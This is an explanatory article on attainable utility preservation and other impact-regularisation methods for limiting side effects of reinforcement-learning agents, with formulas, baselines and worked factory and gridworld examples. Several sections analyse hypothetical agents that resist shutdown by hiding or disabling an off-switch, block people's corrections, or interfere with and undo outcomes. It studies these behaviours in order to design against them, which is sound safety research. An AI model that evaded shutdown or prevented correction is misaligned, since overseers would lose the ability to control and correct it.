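# Attainable utility preservation and impact regularisation as ways to limit the side effects of AI agents

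## Side effects and the idea of penalising impact

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent's designers write the rule for assigning this reward with a task in mind. A side effect is a change the agent causes that the task did not require, usually an unwanted one, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Impact regularisation methods try to limit side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes the world, with larger penalties for larger changes. One of these methods, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures a change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to pursue goals it has not been given.

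### What a reward leaves out

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the paper that set out AUP for the research literature, illustrates the problem with a robotic factory assistant. Its designers reward it for delivering widgets, but the reward doesn't account for the paint cans on the floor, the other machines or the people who work beside it. The robot gets the same reward whether the cans are upright or toppled, so if the quickest way to the delivery point leads through them, a robot that maximises its reward will go through them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an agent whose objective covers only one part of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may do great damage for a very small gain on its task.

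More training does not remove side effects that come from the reward itself. A robot that hits the cans because it steers badly will probably stop with practice, but one that hits them because that way is faster will only get better at it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) considers only the second kind of side effect, which would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible behaviour for the reward as written.

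Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list a penalty for every side effect. Even with penalties for spilled paint and broken machines, and a very large one for injured workers, a robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls, and each new room contains new things to break. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that kicks a credit card under a fridge as it crosses a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. More capable agents also need longer lists. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with a clause against killing anyone and find that a more powerful system needs further clauses against imprisoning people, then against making them unhappy or less free.

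Lindner and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. One part scores the task, and designers can usually write it because the task is what they built the agent for. The other specifies how the agent should behave in its environment on any task, so it has to cover everything else that could happen. They connect this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence in which a description of an action must state both what changes and everything that stays the same. In practice, designers adjust the reward several times, with no guarantee that it will work in a new situation.

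A general remedy may be possible because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better. This rule of thumb has exceptions, and they concede that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Still, it suggests that where the designers specified nothing, an agent should by default leave things as they are unless the task gives it a reason to change them.

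### States, policies and Q-values

Research on impact regularisation mostly models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. In the factory, a state records where the robot is, whether the cans are standing and what condition the machines are in. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function scores each state or action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and Murphy's (2024) survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

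The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy; under the best policy, this total is the attainable utility of the state. The Q-value attaches to a state and an action together. It is the total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

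$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum is over possible next actions $a'$. The no-op, ∅, is the action of doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

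A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the robot earn 10 for delivering a widget, after which the task ends, and let γ be 0.9. If it walks through the paint cans, the first step earns nothing and the second step delivers the widget, so the Q-value of that first step is

$$Q(s,\text{through}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.$$

Going round the cans takes one more step, so the first step of that route has a Q-value of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The no-op also has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, because the best continuation after a pause is still to walk through the cans. Walking through the cans immediately has a higher Q-value, 9, so the robot spills the paint to save a single step.

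### Subtracting impact from the reward

An impact measure is a number that says how much an action or plan changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it. Impact regularisation subtracts a weighted impact measure from the primary reward, the one that scores the assigned task:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{impact}(s,a)$$

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein use μ for the weight in the same scheme, and Krakovna and colleagues use β. The word "regularisation" comes from statistics, where a penalty keeps a model from fitting its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Turner drew the parallel in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post where he first proposed AUP. In his analogy, an agent that pushes the world as far as it can towards one incomplete goal overfits the world to that goal and leaves it in poor shape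 for any other.

Suppose that some measure assigns an impact of 1 to knocking over the cans and 0 to every other action. The first step through the cans then earns −λ instead of 0, so its Q-value falls from 9 to 9 − λ, while the detour's stays at 8.1. The robot therefore takes the detour once λ exceeds 0.9. If the detour is blocked and the only way to deliver the widget is through the cans, the alternative is to stand still forever and earn nothing. The robot will then go through the cans if λ is below 9 and do nothing if λ is above 9. With any weight between 0.9 and 9, the robot behaves as one would want here, knocking over the cans only when the task requires it.

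Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a vase and an omelette. An agent can cross a room without breaking the vase in its path by taking slightly longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. For this reason, they prefer a penalty to a strict prohibition. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

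In the factory example, the 1 for spilled paint came from somebody who had already thought of paint. A useful impact measure has to produce a positive number for the spill, the credit card and everything else without anyone listing them first, and this is most of the difficulty. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes the view that an agent can avoid side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it relative to its objective. If so, a simple measure of change could never be enough. Impact regularisation is an attempt to limit side effects with something cruder than that understanding.

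An impact penalty cannot simply measure physical change, because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, everything an agent does or fails to do has consequences that spread without limit. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for the other candidate, who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should count as low impact despite its enormous consequence, because many other small events could also have swung such a close vote. They want to penalise important change, but "important" is hard to define. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the proposals made up to then, describes the aim as achieving something while doing as little else as possible, but calls its formalisation elusive.

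### Specification as a repeated game

Turner and colleagues motivate penalising impact by noting that designers rarely get a reward function right at the first attempt. Designers do not have to, because they can watch the agent and correct the reward after they see a mistake. Turner and colleagues describe this process as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out and follows a policy that maximises it, and the designers revise the function for the next round. Success means low regret over the whole game, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent collected and the most it could have collected, both scored by the correct reward function.

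Some mistakes in this game are easy to fix. If the robot goes to the wrong end of the factory, a corrected reward sends it back. But a correction doesn't help if the robot has already destroyed something it needs to earn the corrected reward. Suppose the designers notice after a week that they forgot to ask for painted widgets, and they change the reward to 10 for a painted widget and nothing for a bare one. If the paint cans are still standing, the robot has only lost a week. If it has spilled the only paint in the building, it can never earn anything under the new reward, and further rewording won't change that.

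The agent should therefore preserve its ability to optimise the correct reward function, even though nobody can yet write that function down. Turner and colleagues argue that this is feasible because serious damage seldom affects only one goal. A machine in the factory can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it sets back every goal that involves any of them, probably including the correct one. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will then often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, without knowing which it is.

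How much to trust the word "often" depends on how strongly the attainability of different goals is linked, which Turner and colleagues treat as an open question before they turn to experiments. Their first examples are everyday ones, such as a person who goes hiking and so cannot get to the airport as quickly. The link could be weak in some cases. For example, a photograph pinned above a workbench matters to the worker who put it there but to hardly any production goal, so an agent that protected only its ability to pursue production goals would have little reason to spare it.

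The game also requires that the designers stay able to make the correction. A robot gets no reward while it is switched off, so a robot that foresees its own shutdown has a reason to hide in the factory. Turner and colleagues therefore want the penalty to discourage such evasion as well as damage, and this aim shaped AUP's design.

Three years later Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned the story into a precise model. A human knows the true reward function, which captures everything the designers want. The assistant must act without knowing it until the human reveals it at a random moment, and from then on the assistant optimises it. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy before that moment balances the reward the assistant expects to earn in the meantime against its average ability to optimise the reward functions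 that might turn out to be true. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait where many likely customers are close by. In this setting one can define a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the unknown true reward.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the human reveals everything in a single message, at a time the assistant cannot influence. The paper warns that in a shared environment, an agent that tries to keep its own options open might do so by preventing people from correcting it. It also includes a caution about vocabulary. Like most work on side effects, it treats a reward function as the agent's goal, but Turner has argued elsewhere that in many training methods reward is better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to it. The difference doesn't affect the argument for an agent that is assumed to be optimal,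 like the factory robot above, but it may matter a good deal for a trained system.

### From an open problem to AUP

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects as one of five practical research problems in AI safety. They suggested an "impact regularizer" but noted a problem with the simplest version: an agent penalised for every departure from the initial state will resist all change, including changes made by people. In a paper dated 2015 but made public in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never is. In June 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

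Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when he published his forum post later that year. He thought it was a mistake to look for "effects on the world" at all. An agent penalised for all such effects, whoever causes them, has an incentive to stop other agents from causing them, and an agent penalised only for its own effects has an incentive to get others to act for it. He proposed to define impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. His first formula covered every computable utility function, which no real machine could evaluate. His paper with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli followed in 2019 and was formally published in 2020. In that version, the designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent can learn a Q-value for each by ordinary means.

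## How attainable utility preservation is defined

AUP uses the auxiliary reward functions only to measure an action's impact. If an action leaves the agent much more or much less able to earn these rewards than doing nothing for one step would have, AUP treats the action as high-impact and subtracts a penalty from the primary reward.

### The penalty

Turner and colleagues define the penalty in terms of Q-values. Each auxiliary reward function $R_i$ has its own, written $Q_i(s,a)$, which assumes that after action $a$ the agent does whatever is best for $R_i$. With $n$ auxiliary rewards, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

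$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

Each term compares how well the agent could achieve one auxiliary goal after taking the action with how well it could after doing nothing for one step (the no-op). The term is an absolute value, so a gain counts as much as a loss. The no-op always has a penalty of zero. If these values are plotted as a point with one coordinate per auxiliary goal, the penalty is the distance between the point for acting and the point for the no-op, summed along the axes.

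All of these numbers measure what the agent could achieve, although the designers presumably care more about what people can achieve. When he wrote *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered measuring people's attainable utilities directly, but he thought this would be complicated and that using the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy would lead to better behaviour anyway.

In an invented example, a box blocks the factory robot's way to the delivery point. The robot can carry the box aside or shove it into a corner, where it will stay wedged permanently. The designer has supplied three auxiliary rewards: one for time spent at the charging station, one for boxes brought to the loading bay and one for boxes stacked on a shelf. The Q-values are as follows.

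| First action | Charging | Loading bay | Shelf | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Carry the box aside | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Wedge it in the corner | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Carrying the box leaves slightly less time for charging and for the loading bay, and happens to move the box slightly nearer the shelf. The three changes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4. Wedging the box does not affect charging but makes the other two goals harder to achieve from then on, with changes of 0, 6 and 3.

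### The scale and the AUP reward

A penalty of 9 means little until one knows the units. If the designer multiplies a reward function by 10, all its Q-values grow tenfold while the best way to pursue it stays the same, so the size of the raw penalty is partly an accident of how somebody wrote the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale. When the auxiliary rewards are all positive, the designer can use the agent's total prospects after doing nothing:

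$$\text{scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Dividing the first sum by the second gives the scaled penalty, written $p(s,a)$ here. The AUP reward, which the agent actually maximises, is the primary reward minus λ times this ratio:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,p(s,a), \qquad p = \text{penalty} / \text{scale}$$

In the example, the scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the scaled penalty for carrying the box aside is 0.67 × 0.4/24, or about 0.011. The scaled penalty for wedging it is 0.67 × 9/24, or about 0.251.

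Suppose that delivering a widget earns a reward of 1 and that γ is 0.996. If the robot wedges the box, it delivers the widget two steps later, so the route is worth $0.996^2$, or about 0.992, without a penalty. If it carries the box aside, it delivers the widget four steps later, and the route is worth about 0.984. An ordinary agent would therefore wedge the box. Suppose also that the later steps incur no penalty. The AUP agent then values wedging at 0.992 − 0.251 = 0.741 and carrying at 0.984 − 0.011 = 0.973, so it carries the box. Any λ above about 0.022 would change the agent's choice, because without a penalty the slower route is worth only about 0.008 less.

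Dividing by the total prospects removes only some of the arbitrariness. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to every auxiliary reward in every state. This also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but with γ at 0.996 it raises every Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.996) = 25. The scale rises from 24 to 99, while the penalty for wedging stays at 9 because the constant cancels in each difference. The scaled penalty for the same damage therefore falls from 0.375 to about 0.09. Multiplying only the charging reward by 100 would have a similar effect, because the charging goal would make up most of the scale but add nothing to the penalty for wedging.

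The scale can instead be the penalty for some mild action. Turner and colleagues show that a constant added to the rewards then cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. If carrying a box is the mild action, the penalty for wedging is always 9/0.4 = 22.5 times as large. Turner also used this idea in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The impact of sending that signal would be the unit, and the designers would give the agent a budget of such units. Because one such action might by chance have an unusually large impact, he suggested using the smallest non-zero impact among, say, 50 similar actions.

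For larger environments, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) dropped the scale and used the average change per auxiliary reward. The penalty would then be 3λ for wedging the box and about 0.13λ for carrying it. This version is simpler, but the designer has to choose λ to suit the units of the auxiliary rewards.

### Learning the Q-values

The Q-values were given in the factory example, but a real agent has to obtain them. If it has an accurate model of its environment, it can compute them, work out the AUP reward for every state and action, and then plan for that reward as it would for any other. Otherwise it can learn the Q-values through Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of estimates and updates an entry after each step.

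Turner and colleagues run this correction for all the reward functions at once. Say the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. For each auxiliary reward it computes a target, which is the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the same table:

$$\text{target}_i = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this target:

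$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(\text{target}_i - Q_i(s,a)\right)$$

The agent also makes the same correction to a table for the AUP reward, computing the penalty from its current auxiliary estimates. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the default in the gridworld experiments, it maintains 31 tables. It uses only the AUP table to choose its actions, apart from some random exploration.

The agent can learn about an auxiliary goal without pursuing it. Each target uses the highest value for that goal among the possible next actions, regardless of which action the agent then takes, so the agent can update every table from the same experience.

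Suppose the robot has never wedged a box, and its loading-bay table lists 8 for both wedging and doing nothing, so the loading-bay goal adds nothing to the penalty for wedging. Then the robot wedges a box, earns no loading-bay reward, and reaches a state whose best entry in that table is 2. The target is 0.996 × 2, or about 2. With α at 0.5, the estimate for wedging falls from 8 to about 5, and the goal now adds about 3 to the penalty. After a few more wedged boxes, the goal adds close to the 6 in the example.

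The AUP reward therefore changes during training. Turner and colleagues prove that both the reward and the AUP table converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning. But an agent that learns this way wedges boxes before it learns that doing so is penalised. In their work on larger environments, Turner and colleagues point out that AUP limits the side effects of the trained policy, and that the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training. In that work, the agent first learned the auxiliary Q-values, which then stayed fixed while it trained on the AUP reward.

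### Why the true reward need not be in the set

The formula in *Towards a New Impact Measure* used every computable utility function, so it automatically included any computable statement of what people want. A finite auxiliary set might not include one, and Turner and colleagues do not assume that it contains the true reward function. In their experiments, they drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1, so these rewards did not describe what people want.

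Turner recalled on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had wanted an agent that could be basically unaware of the true human goal and still do well. This depends on the agent's abilities to pursue different goals rising and falling together. Most goals in a factory require the robot to move about, have working tools and be switched on, so an action that takes away one of these reduces its ability to pursue many goals at once. In the box example, the true reward might be for delivering widgets while keeping the boxes within the workers' reach. The robot's calculations don't include this reward, but they use the damage to the loading-bay and shelf goals as a proxy for damage to the true goal.

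The stand-in can fail, because the method protects something nobody mentioned only if harming it also makes at least some of the auxiliary goals harder to achieve. If the designer had supplied only the charging goal, wedging the box would have had a penalty of zero, because the robot's access to the charger stays the same. Carrying the box aside would still have had a penalty of 0.67 × 0.2/10, or about 0.013, so the penalty would have slightly favoured the harmful route.

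Turner and colleagues infer the correlation between an agent's abilities to pursue different goals mainly from their results. They argue that if these abilities were unrelated, one would expect to generate an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", yet five were enough in one small test environment. A single auxiliary reward worked well in the larger environments, so they suspect that the optimal value of a state is heavily correlated across reward functions. This is reasonable evidence about those environments, but it doesn't show how strong the correlation is in a factory or an office.

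Turner and colleagues also suggest, speculatively, a way to make the auxiliary set less arbitrary. An agent could be trained to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with the equipment, keeping the Q-values it learned for each task. A later agent with a more ambitious task could use the earlier ones as its auxiliary goals. It would then be penalised for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to write a separate penalty for each.

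### Why gains in ability count as well

Nobody minds if a robot becomes better at pursuing the true goal. One could therefore penalise only losses, replacing each absolute difference with

$$\max\left(Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,a),\,0\right)$$

This would change very little in the box example. The penalty for wedging would still be 9, and the penalty for carrying the box aside would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

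The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage behaviour such as the robot hiding in the factory to avoid being switched off. Suppose the robot predicts that someone will shut it down on the next step if it does nothing. If it hides, it stays on and can still achieve its auxiliary goals, so every auxiliary Q-value is higher than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero and would not deter the robot from hiding. Penalising the absolute difference makes hiding one of its most heavily penalised actions.

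For example, if the robot would earn 0.05 on each of the three auxiliary goals during its last step before shutdown, each Q-value for doing nothing is 0.05. If it hides, the Q-values are 10, 8 and 6. The changes add up to 23.85, and the scale, which is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, is 0.15. The ratio is therefore 159. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for hiding is more than 100, compared with a primary reward of 1 for delivering the widget.

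The same rule discourages the robot from switching itself off when no one has asked it to. If doing nothing would leave it running with prospects of 10, 8 and 6, shutting down would lose nearly all of that total of 24, and the penalty would be close to λ. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to cause it. The absolute difference does this by penalising both gains and losses relative to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

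*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a broader reason for counting gains. Some actions improve an agent's position for almost any goal, and an agent with an imperfect goal could use that advantage against the people around it. Turner's example is developing powerful general-purpose optimisation algorithms, which would raise nearly all attainable utilities and so incur a large penalty, even though it breaks nothing. A narrow improvement to an algorithm, which mainly helps with the task at hand, would change few of them.

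AUP also penalises improvements people would welcome. A robot that repairs a broken machine makes many kinds of widget easier to produce, and AUP penalises those gains as much as equal losses. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that penalising all differences can impede desirable change more than penalising only decreases. In their tests with one choice of baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled an off-switch, while agents penalised for all differences did not. They add that this contrast disappeared in another environment, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. The shutdown argument therefore depends on how being stopped affects the auxiliary Q-values. The forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that, apart from shutdown, the choice between penalising only decreases and penalising all differences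 affected their results in only one combination of baseline and environment.

Later papers have taken different positions on penalising gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing at each step but averages only the negative changes, on the grounds that only harmful effects should be penalised. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a separate utility function for access to the off-switch. This function takes strict priority over an AUP-style penalty, which takes priority over the task, so penalising gains is no longer needed to stop the agent from evading shutdown.

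### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The hiding example assumed that doing nothing for one step would lead straight to shutdown. If shutdown takes two steps, the penalty as defined so far can miss the evasion completely, because $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the value of doing nothing once and then acting as well as possible for goal $i$. This value includes whatever the agent could still achieve after that one step.

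Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off-switch. An agent will enter a permanent off state unless it disables the switch in one of its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250, so the Q-value of disabling the switch on the first step is 250.

Turner and colleagues give the value of doing nothing on the first step as γ/(1 − γ), which is 249, and so arrive at a penalty of 1. Turner repeats the figure in his dissertation, but it doesn't agree with their definition of a Q-value. An agent that does nothing on the first step is still on during that step and earns 1. It can then disable the switch on the second step and stay on forever, which is worth another 0.996 × 250 = 249. The total is 250, the same as the value of disabling the switch at once, so the correct penalty is 0. The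 correction strengthens their point, since it shows that the one-step comparison misses the effect entirely.

If the agent waits until the second step to disable the switch, the penalty is 249, because disabling it is still worth 250 while doing nothing earns 1 and leads to shutdown. An agent that plans ahead can avoid this by disabling the switch on the first step, when the penalty is zero.

Harmful effects can be delayed in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. Right after the agent's action, the vase is intact, and an agent with the goal of protecting it could still lift it off. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the situation that AUP compares the agent's next action with, so the agent is not penalised at any step for breaking it.

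The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates several steps of doing nothing after the action and compares attainable utilities only at the end. One simulated sequence begins with the action and continues with no-ops, and the other consists of no-ops throughout. If $V_i$ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$, and $k$ is the number of no-ops that follow the first step, the penalty becomes

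$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,V_i(s_{a,\varnothing^k}) - V_i(s_{\varnothing,\varnothing^k})\,\right|$$

where the subscripts list the steps that lead to each state. For the off-switch, one simulated no-op after the first step is enough. Disabling the switch and then doing nothing leaves the agent on, with an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing twice leaves it off, with an attainable utility of 0. The penalty for disabling the switch on the first step rises from 0 to 250.

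The length of the rollout matters, because a comparison at a single moment misses anything that happens later. Turner and colleagues ran theirs up to the ninth time step, which was long enough for their small environments. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged attainable utilities over every step of an endless rollout, giving later steps less weight. An effect can also fade before the comparison takes place. For example, an agent might improve itself temporarily and lose the improvement while it waits. *Towards a New Impact Measure* therefore calculates the penalty both immediately and after the wait, and uses the larger value.

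Rollouts require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. An agent that only learns Q-values from experience has no such model, which is why the model-free version of AUP disabled the off-switch in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

### What λ controls

Turner and colleagues say that λ can be read, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the primary reward might be wrong. But λ is meaningful only relative to the size of that reward. If the designer multiplies the primary reward by 10, they must also multiply λ by 10 to keep the agent's behaviour the same.

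In their experiments there is a sharp limit at λ = 1, which comes from how the tasks end. An episode is one run of the task, and in most of their test environments it ends when the agent reaches the goal and earns a primary reward of 1. After that, the agent can earn no auxiliary reward either. If the final action earns none itself, every auxiliary Q-value for that action is 0, and the penalty is

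$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,0 - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right| = \text{scale}(s)$$

The ratio of penalty to scale is therefore 1 whatever the auxiliary rewards are, and the AUP reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent receives 0.33. With λ at 1.1, it would receive −0.1, so it never finishes the task, because it can do nothing forever and receive 0. The penalty applies whether or not finishing causes harm, because the end of an episode, like a shutdown, leaves the agent unable to receive any more reward.

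If the delivery ends the episode in the earlier example of the robot and its box, the delivery reward becomes 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67, carrying the box aside is worth about 0.314 and wedging it about 0.076, so the robot prefers to carry the box but would wedge it if that were the only way to reach the delivery point. At λ = 0.8, carrying is worth about 0.18 and wedging about −0.10, so a robot that could not carry the box would stand still.

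Turner and colleagues suggest choosing λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the robot stands still until λ falls to about 0.98, when it starts carrying the box aside. Wedging becomes better than standing still only below about 0.73, and better than carrying only below about 0.02. A designer who stopped lowering λ as soon as the robot delivered a widget would therefore leave it far above the dangerous range. The procedure works when the penalty for the harmful route is much larger than the penalty for the harmless one. If the auxiliary set contained only the charging goal, no value of λ would make the robot choose to carry the box.

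In the larger environments, Turner and colleagues raised λ instead of lowering it. They began training with a very small λ and increased it steadily, so that the agent could learn the task first and then learn to do it with fewer side effects. They warn that if the penalty is too large before the agent has had time to adapt, the agent will avoid the penalty by doing nothing. This increase happens within a single training run, whereas lowering λ is a way to choose which agent to deploy.

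Neither approach shows in advance which λ is safe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticise the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ to meet a given safety target, and no formal guarantee about how often the agent will violate that target. They also object that it requires a Q-function for every auxiliary reward, which is easy to provide in a gridworld but much harder for an agent with too many states to list in a table.

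## What the agent is compared with, and other measures of impact

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step and measures the difference in attainable utilities. A designer could change either the comparison or the measure. Krakovna and colleagues split any impact penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison, and the deviation measure is a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline. If $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $s'_t$ the baseline state and $d$ the deviation measure, the impact of the action at time $t$ is $d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$.

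Researchers can combine any baseline with any deviation measure, which lets them test which of the two causes a bad incentive. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines with three deviation measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. They attributed two kinds of bad behaviour, interference and offsetting, to the baseline, and a third, indifference to the size of the damage, to the deviation measure.

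### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent is penalised for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example from Turner and colleagues.

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant to show the consequence. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents that used the starting state as the baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility therefore knocked the dish off the belt, although an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

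This behaviour is called interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines it exactly. The definition sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so the agent maximises only the impact term, and uses a chosen baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. If some other policy scores higher than the baseline, the impact term creates an incentive to interfere.

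### Inaction from the outset

The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

The inaction baseline causes trouble when the task is to change the default outcome. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. Suppose the weighted penalty is 1 per step. If the agent rescues the vase with 18 steps left and then stands still, it ends with 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4 of those steps, it ends with 50 − 4 = 46. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing its rescue, which Krakovna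 and colleagues call offsetting. Most of the penalties they tested with the inaction baseline produced this behaviour. The clear exceptions were penalties that count only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty to offset.

Randomness makes it harder to compare the agent's actions with inaction. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person do so in those cases, but should not break the vase in the others. A comparison with the average outcome of inaction doesn't distinguish these cases. The agent's actions should instead be compared with what the person was actually going to do, which a programmer can find in a simulation by fixing the random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues know of no way to do this outside a simulation.

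### Inaction at each step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses. It is the state that would have followed the agent's previous state if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. Rescuing the vase is then penalised once, in the same step as the reward, and putting it back would only add another penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting with every deviation measure they tried.

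Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about why the world is in a good state for the true reward. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody arranged things well before the agent arrived. The baseline of inaction from the outset assumes that ongoing processes would arrange things well if the agent did not interfere. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people and processes that keep readjusting to what the agent does.

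Stepwise inaction handles some delayed effects poorly. Inaction rollouts catch many of them, but Krakovna and colleagues describe one they miss. An agent has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase and the agent incurs a penalty, whether or not it means to close the door afterwards. One step later, the agent is outside and the door is still open. Doing nothing would now lead to a broken vase, so the baseline includes the breakage and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. With AUP's absolute differences, closing the door would even incur a penalty, because it changes what the agent can later do with the vase.

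If the agent is compared with inaction from the outset, the vase stays whole in the comparison, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper recommends this baseline for that reason, although four of its five authors had earlier proposed a version of the stepwise baseline. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own action. This offsetting is desirable because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the rescue. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset in both cases.

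To keep only the welcome kind of offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest changing the task reward. The designer can reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. In the earlier arithmetic, a reward of 3 per step would outweigh the penalty of 1, and the agent would leave the vase intact. This seems a fair demand, since specifying what counts as a finished task is the part of the reward designers are best placed to write. But unwanted offsetting can return if the designer carelessly rewards the rescue rather than the vase staying whole.

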